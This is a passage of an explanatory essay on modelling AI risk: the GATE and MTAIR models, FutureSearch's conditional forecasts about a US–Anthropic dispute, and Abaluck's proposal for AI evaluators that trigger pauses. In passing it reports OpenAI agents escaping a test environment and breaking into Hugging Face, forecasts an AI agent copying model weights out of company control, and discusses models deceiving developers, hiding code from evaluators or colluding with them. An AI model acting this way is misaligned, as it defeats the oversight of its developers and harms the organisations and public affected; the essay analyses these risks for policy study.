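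The argument over the figures and whether to use them continued in 2025. In January, President Trump disbanded the group of US agencies that had set a common carbon cost and withdrew its guidance. In December, *Nature* retracted an influential 2024 study that had projected far larger losses than DICE does. Other economists had shown that faulty data for Uzbekistan alone strongly affected its results. The retraction does not show that the low estimates are right.

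### GATE: from computing power to growth and back

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, released *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a similar model of AI automation with three modules.

The first turns investment into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better software. Investment can go towards buying chips, designing better ones or improving algorithms. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, whereas only newly bought chips benefit from better designs. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and building capacity quickly costs extra.

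The second module turns compute into automation. Write C for the compute behind the most capable AI system, T for the amount needed to automate every task, and f₀ for the share of tasks that AI already does. Automation starts to rise when C is within Δ factors of ten of T. From then on, the automated share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

Suppose full automation needs 10³⁵ operations, Δ is 5, and AI already does 10% of tasks. Automation begins to rise at 10³⁰ operations, and each tenfold increase in compute then automates another 18% of tasks. A developer can also give a trained system more computing time for each task. In one of Erdil and colleagues' examples, increasing this time a hundredfold has the same effect as increasing training compute tenfold.

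The third module turns automation into output. AI systems act as extra workers on the tasks they can do, but the economy still needs the other tasks, so these become bottlenecks. With GATE's default settings, one can calculate how much output would grow if AI supplied unlimited labor for the automated tasks while the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same:

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
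|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

The extra output pays for more chips and research, which feed into the first module again. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub explains that AI turns labor into something an economy can accumulate, as it does machines, which is why growth can accelerate so much. As in DICE, a planner makes all the investment decisions, and in the default version the planner knows the future exactly.

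### Growth of 23% in 2027

The default settings give economic growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the early acceleration "far too aggressive to be plausible", and adds that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent it. This is probably partly because the planner invests enormous sums knowing that automation will pay, while real investors don't know this and can't collect all the benefits of their research.

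Two optional settings address these problems. One makes the planner undervalue research. The other replaces perfect knowledge with several possible automation curves, each with a probability. When events contradict a curve, the planner removes it and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. For example, if three curves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second is removed, the others rise to 71% and 29%.

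The laws of probability require exactly these revisions. But in every simulation, the true curve is one of the candidates. If real automation followed none of them, the planner would eventually eliminate every curve and have nothing left to rescale.

Erdil and colleagues list many other limitations. Some make the model's growth too fast, such as the assumption that training data never runs short. Leaving out AI's effect on research in other fields probably makes growth too slow. The model also treats physical and mental work alike, ignores competition between AI companies, and produces no wages or interest rates that economists could compare with real ones.

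For conditional forecasts about safety, GATE's most serious omission is the harm from epidemics, wars and accidents. Its governments also never react to events. A user can impose a limit on training runs or a tax on chips and estimate the economic cost in lost growth, but can't use GATE to judge whether the rule is worth having. The default planner can never benefit from such a limit, because it already chooses the best possible path for consumption and removing some of its options can't improve on that.

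### How far MTAIR turned its map into numbers

An earlier project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), starts from catastrophic harm and maps the main disagreements about the risk of it from advanced AI and how those disagreements depend on each other. The map covers the routes to highly capable AI, the speed of progress, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, the effects of safety research, and the ways humans could lose control. The software could hold probabilities, but the project quantified only a small part of the map.

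*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes that part. It implements the six steps of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, from the feasibility of dangerous AI systems to a permanent catastrophe, and multiplies their probabilities. The numbers came from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Their median risk estimate was 9.15%, but they disagreed greatly, and a few did not accept the six steps. When the software fitted a probability distribution to a selection of the answers, half of it lay below 1% and a tenth above 15%.

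Users can also add general arguments, such as the poor record of long-range predictions, and choose how much weight each deserves. This makes disagreements easier to locate. But every input is an opinion, and the model has no equations for how compute, money or policy would change those opinions. Participants in a later workshop also found some steps hard to apply. For example, one step requires $1 trillion in damage before a takeover, which doesn't fit a takeover by quiet manipulation.

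*Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a successor, AMTAIR, which aims to extract such models automatically from written arguments. That could save the months of work that Carlsmith's model took, but the probabilities would still need a source.

### Adding harm to a model of AI

Adding a damage equation to GATE would introduce most of the problems of the climate models, beginning with the choice of curve. GATE's automation equation already has this problem. Erdil and colleagues chose a straight line on a logarithmic scale because it is simple, and nobody has observed an economy in which AI does most of the work.

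A planner who cares more about the future cuts emissions faster in DICE and invests more in AI in GATE, because the benefits of AI arrive later. If GATE included harm from AI, a lower discount rate would give more weight to both future growth and future disasters, so it could raise or lower AI investment. GATE's default discounts future well-being at 5% a year, compared with 1% in the DICE draft. Well-being in 50 years therefore counts for about 8% of its present value in GATE and 61% in the DICE draft.

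Weitzman's point would matter even more. In the invented example, an AI capability raises the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 0.5% to 2%. If an epidemic costs 10% of a year's output, the capability causes an expected loss of 0.15% of output a year, which would hardly affect the decision of a planner expecting growth of 23%. But if the extra 1.5 points were a yearly risk of permanent collapse, the chance of a collapse within 30 years would be 36%. The planner's decision would then depend almost entirely on the share of epidemics that end in collapse, and there is no data on that share.

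AI also raises problems that climate modelers don't have. Temperature is a physical quantity with a long record, and economists can study how hot years affect harvests. Effective compute is a poor substitute for temperature because two systems with the same amount can differ greatly in how much they help someone make a virus. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models is one of the few direct measurements of that help. Its estimate of the models' effect on success at laboratory tasks ranged from a reduction to more than a doubling, and success at those tasks is still several steps away from deaths.

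People also respond to AI risks deliberately, whereas the atmosphere doesn't react to anyone's plans. An attacker can switch to the least protected system, and a government can restrict the technology after a scare. A damage curve estimated before a new safeguard is introduced could be wrong soon afterward. Because models like GATE advance a year at a time, several generations of AI systems could appear within one step.

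### Coherent equations and correct inputs

An integrated model prevents contradictions between forecasts. If a user added the epidemic example to GATE and ran many simulations, every probability would come from counting outcomes in the same set of simulated futures, so the forecasts would always be consistent with one another.

The numbers would be just as consistent with each other if the user entered 20% instead of 2% for the risk with the capability, but the overall risk would rise from 1.4% to 12.2%. In DICE, too, both damage curves give consistent results, but the cost of carbon is more than twice as high with one as with the other.

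The equations have another advantage over surveys and markets because a user can impose a limit on training runs and rerun the model to estimate its effect. This gives an interventional forecast directly, since the user imposes the limit without also introducing a crisis or anything else that might have caused it. The forecast's accuracy still depends on how well the equations describe the world's response.

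AI forecasters could estimate the missing inputs, such as the number of people who would try to cause an epidemic, and the model could then calculate the overall risk. Asking the forecasters for that risk directly would also be useful, because a mismatch with the model's result could help the user find a wrong input or equation.

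## Automated forecasts and AI regulation

Anyone can already buy an AI-generated conditional forecast about AI policy for a few dollars. FutureSearch sells a service in which the user states an outcome and a condition, and the system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the system makes the two forecasts jointly because separate runs would give inconsistent results. More ambitiously, the economist Jason Abaluck has proposed letting AI forecasters read AI companies' internal records and pausing development if a forecast is high enough.

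### When would the government lift its restriction?

FutureSearch's main example starts with the US government's decision on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered even foreign employees of US companies, and that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The date of Fable's return seemed to depend on why the government had acted, and outsiders could only guess at the reason.

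FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) therefore considers four possible causes. An analyst used the company's AI forecaster to estimate how likely each cause was and what would follow from it. These were the forecasts on June 23:

| Assumed cause | Probability | Median date of return for US users | Chance that Fable returns weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials made an honest mistake | 10% | July 3 | 14% |
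| The models are dangerous in anyone's hands | 8% | September 18 | 58% |
| Foreign access is a real danger | 30% | July 9 | 21% |
| The government wants political leverage | 52% | July 9 | 22% |

By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a weakened Fable was

0.10 × 14% + 0.08 × 58% + 0.30 × 21% + 0.52 × 22% = 24%

Medians can't be averaged like this, so a forecaster has to average the four chances of a return by each date, then find the date when the average reaches 50%. This method gave July 10, while a single direct forecast gave July 2. The analyst trusted the first method more and published July 9. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, so the direct forecast was closer. Splitting the question by cause didn't help here, though one case can't show which method is better in general.

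The cause of the ban also mattered less than FutureSearch's documentation suggests. Three of the four causes, with a combined probability of 92%, had median return dates within six days of one another, although the documentation describes the return date as depending "almost entirely" on why the ban happened.

The biggest error appeared in all four scenarios. The analyst expected foreign customers to wait until about spring 2027 to get Fable back, and gave only a 5% chance that they would have it by July 1. They got it back the same day as Americans. The analyst had been especially confident that Americans would get it back first, because the AI forecaster predicted this in every scenario, even when it forecast each group of users separately. But the same forecaster had made all of these forecasts, so it could easily repeat the same mistake in each one.

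FutureSearch counted its other three main forecasts as successes, which seems generous. One was a 50% chance that the dispute would end in a compromise, which the article described as foreign access staying limited or returning in phases, but that didn't happen. The four conditional dates still can't be scored because nobody has established the cause of the order.

The process was also less automatic than the service might suggest. A FutureSearch developer describes it in *world modeling the us vs anthropic standoff on claude fable* (2026). The 33 most important forecasts contradicted one another, so the developer used Claude to look for inconsistencies and then fixed them by hand. When asked whether the conditional forecasts were good, the developer answered "I don't know" and was not aware of any evaluation of conditional accuracy. A superforecaster who read some of the forecasts thought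 they looked very good.

### Asking what a decision would cause

A government considering a new law needs an interventional forecast, which estimates what the law would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows that an ordinary conditional forecast can badly mislead it. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model estimated 62% if the United States passed a law pausing frontier AI training by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

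Opus 5 gave the pause law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that Congress would pass the law so quickly only after a shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would probably cause the disaster. The forecast was sensible, but a policymaker who compared the two numbers would conclude that a pause is dangerous.

FutureSearch offers a separate function, called "decision", that forecasts the outcome under each option a user lists. The method is a set of instructions added to the prompt, which tell the forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person, assume that the decision comes soon, and count every consequence, including other people's reactions. FutureSearch's *Decision* claims that this answers a causal question because the system reasons only about what a choice would cause, not what it would reveal.

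FutureSearch describes what it asks the model to do. Finding out whether the model succeeds would require comparing its forecasts with known effects, for instance in simulated worlds where researchers can impose a condition. FutureSearch doesn't report such a test and instead relies on having read the model's reasoning, which it considers as good as a great human forecaster's advice.

FutureSearch admits that its method needs four things: a specific decision-maker, context from that person, a decision that comes soon, and a decision that is hard to reverse. A foundation choosing whether to make a grant fits these conditions, but Congress fits them poorly because hundreds of people decide, often late, and can change the law again. FutureSearch also acknowledges that it didn't fix the pause example.

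The earlier version of FutureSearch's documentation reserved conditional forecasts for choices the user controls, while *Forecast* also recommends them for decisions by regulators and governments. In one example, FutureSearch forecasts when an AI agent will first copy the weights of a near-frontier model out of a company's control. The median date is August 2028 without a new law, and October 2029 with one that requires incident reporting, an official investigator and real-time monitoring of frontier training runs. FutureSearch concludes that the law "buys about thirteen and a half months". Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody will be able to check the difference directly.

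The service has another problem with rare disasters, because it limits ordinary yes-or-no forecasts to between 3% and 97%. If the same limits apply to conditional forecasts, as the documentation implies, epidemic risks of 2% with an AI capability and 0.5% without it would both appear as 3%, and the capability would seem to make no difference.

### Track records without conditional scores

Alexander says that two of FutureSearch's competitors, Mantic and Preseen, also offer conditional forecasts as an explicit feature. There is evidence that all three companies are skilled at forecasting ordinary questions. De Neufville reports that Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete, and that Mantic's bot was fifth in the summer contest as of August 20. FutureSearch also competes on Metaculus and ForecastBench.

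FutureSearch's *Published forecasts* includes a few results. The system gave a 93% chance that Anthropic's shares would trade publicly before OpenAI's, which they did. Its median date for the pricing of Anthropic's shares was November 24, 2026, six days after the actual date. The page also lists conditional and decision forecasts, but shows no results for them.

None of the three companies seems to have published accuracy scores for conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's developer suggested taking pairs of past events with known outcomes, having the system forecast one given the other, and scoring the answers immediately. This test would be useful and inexpensive, although the system's searches could turn up later information, and it would measure the accuracy of ordinary conditional forecasts rather than causal ones.

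### A forecast that triggers a pause

Many existing proposals would require AI companies to act once a model demonstrates a dangerous capability. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) argues that this could be too late, because tests may miss the capability that matters. Abaluck proposes instead that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier AI company.

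Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company continued its current or planned work. A high enough forecast would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause followed by a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

This rule for ending a pause is an advantage. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Fable's return conditional on fully resolving the concerns about jailbreaks, which security experts considered impossible. It then lifted the order after less than three weeks. Euronews (2026) reports that the administration was satisfied, at least for now, with the steps Anthropic had taken.

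Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. Each must fix five things, illustrated here with a future OpenAI model:

| What the forecast must fix | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 through a general API before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, checking customers and restricting access |
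| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The incident wouldn't have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Before the forecasts have any legal force, the evaluators must show that inside information helps them beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They must also predict events closer to the dangers, such as laboratory troubleshooting scores, biosecurity failures short of disaster, and how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. On both kinds of question, they should beat superforecasters or prediction markets. Until they match superforecasters, people would also make forecasts, though less often than the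 evaluators do.

Current state laws mostly require information after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that these laws would clearly cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Abaluck's evaluators could in principle estimate how much such an incident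 raises the risk, but none of these reporting duties depends on a forecast of that kind.

### A high forecast prevents its own test

If a forecast of high risk stops a deployment, the forecast's condition is never met, so nobody can score it. An evaluator that constantly raised false alarms would therefore never be proved wrong.

Suppose companies ask to deploy 100 models. The evaluators put the risk of a disaster at 5% for ten of them and 0.1% for each of the rest, and the regulator blocks the ten. The 5% forecasts can't be checked against outcomes because those models aren't deployed. Years without a disaster from the other 90 would hardly distinguish a good evaluator from one who dangerously underestimates the risk. If 0.1% is right for each of them, there is a 91% chance of no disaster, and if the true risk is five times as high, that chance is still 64%.

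Abaluck proposes using the same format for events that happen often, such as security incidents short of disaster, signs that models can copy themselves, and results on tests of persuasion. This would quickly expose a poor evaluator. It would also show whether access to company records helps, which nobody knows yet.

But Lee and colleagues found in their simulations that accuracy on common events doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare ones. An evaluator that overestimates the probability of rare disasters, as every model did in the simulated cities, could block many safe models and still forecast release dates well.

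The audit that follows a pause could provide some of the missing evidence. Evaluators could forecast what the auditors will find, such as whether novices using the model can complete a certain laboratory task. The auditors could score that forecast even if the company never releases the model.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A regulator can't decide whether to block an AI model based on a forecast of overall risk that already accounts for that decision. Suppose a model carries a 5% risk of disaster if a company deploys it and 0.1% if it doesn't, and the regulator blocks any model with a forecast above 2%. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 2% gets the model blocked, which makes the true risk 0.1%, and any other forecast lets the company deploy it, which makes the true risk 5%.

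A forecast that assumes deployment avoids this problem, because 5% is correct whatever the regulator decides. But evaluators that know about the rule could still mistakenly reason that the regulator would allow deployment only after finding the model safe, so a world with deployment is probably a safe one. Conditional markets have the same selection problem. The question should therefore be what would happen if the company deployed the model as it is now, whether or not a regulator would allow it.

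Companies will also respond to forecasts, and Abaluck considers it a success if a high forecast leads a company to add safeguards. But unless the forecast's condition is precise, those safeguards could make a good forecast look like a false alarm. Abaluck's example handles this well by assuming that OpenAI adds no enhanced safeguards. If OpenAI does add them, the forecast no longer applies and the evaluators have to make a new one.

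The fixed deadline in the same example is a weakness. A model released at the start of January 2028 would have 17 months to contribute to a disaster by June 2029, while one released in May would have 13. The forecast risk could therefore drop during a pause even if nothing had become safer. Measuring the period from deployment would solve this.

### Companies and models that hide information

A company could also lower its forecast by hiding records. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check that the records are complete, with large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. The evaluators would be different models from different developers, and the companies wouldn't know which ones the agency was using. This should make it harder for a company's models to collude with the evaluators.

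Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely stop models from hiding code from evaluators, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts. That is reasonable, but the amount of concealment is another quantity that nobody can measure well. An evaluator that assumes too much of it would also raise the forecasts for honest companies.

The evaluators would be a security risk because they would read the secrets of competing companies. Abaluck proposes running them without outside network access, releasing only their probabilities and giving the regulator sealed explanations. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also started in an environment without internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

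### Choosing the threshold and the remedy

Abaluck leaves the threshold for a pause to later work, but says that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. Much lower probabilities could also justify a pause, since a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people amounts to at least 1,000 expected deaths.

The regulator also needs a rule for combining several risks. Abaluck suggests it might use the largest one. Three independent risks of 2% would then together count as 2%, although the chance of at least one disaster is 5.9%.

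Even a perfect forecast of the risk from deployment wouldn't show which remedy to choose. Abaluck grants that forecasts of how each remedy would change the risk matter more for that decision, but expects them to depend heavily on the remedy's details. The dashboard would therefore show that some action is needed, and people would have to work out which action to take.

The causal requirement in the GPT-7 example makes this harder. A disaster counts only if GPT-7 contributed to it, so the forecast leaves out the risk that attackers might use a competitor's model if GPT-7 were blocked. Suppose GPT-7 has a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster, and blocking it would leave a 4% chance that the same attackers succeed with another model. Blocking it would then reduce the risk by one percentage point instead of five. To compare remedies, evaluators would have to forecast the total risk under each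 one.

Some systems already attempt parts of this without access to company records. The Forecasting Research Institute published preliminary forecasts under different policies when it launched its AIRO dashboard, and FutureSearch's decision function can compare several laws in one request. A regulator could start by having such systems forecast the effects of smaller measures. For example, they could forecast how a new screening rule would change the share of dangerous DNA orders that suppliers accept. If the regulator first applied the rule to randomly chosen suppliers, it could measure the actual effect within months and score the forecasts against it.
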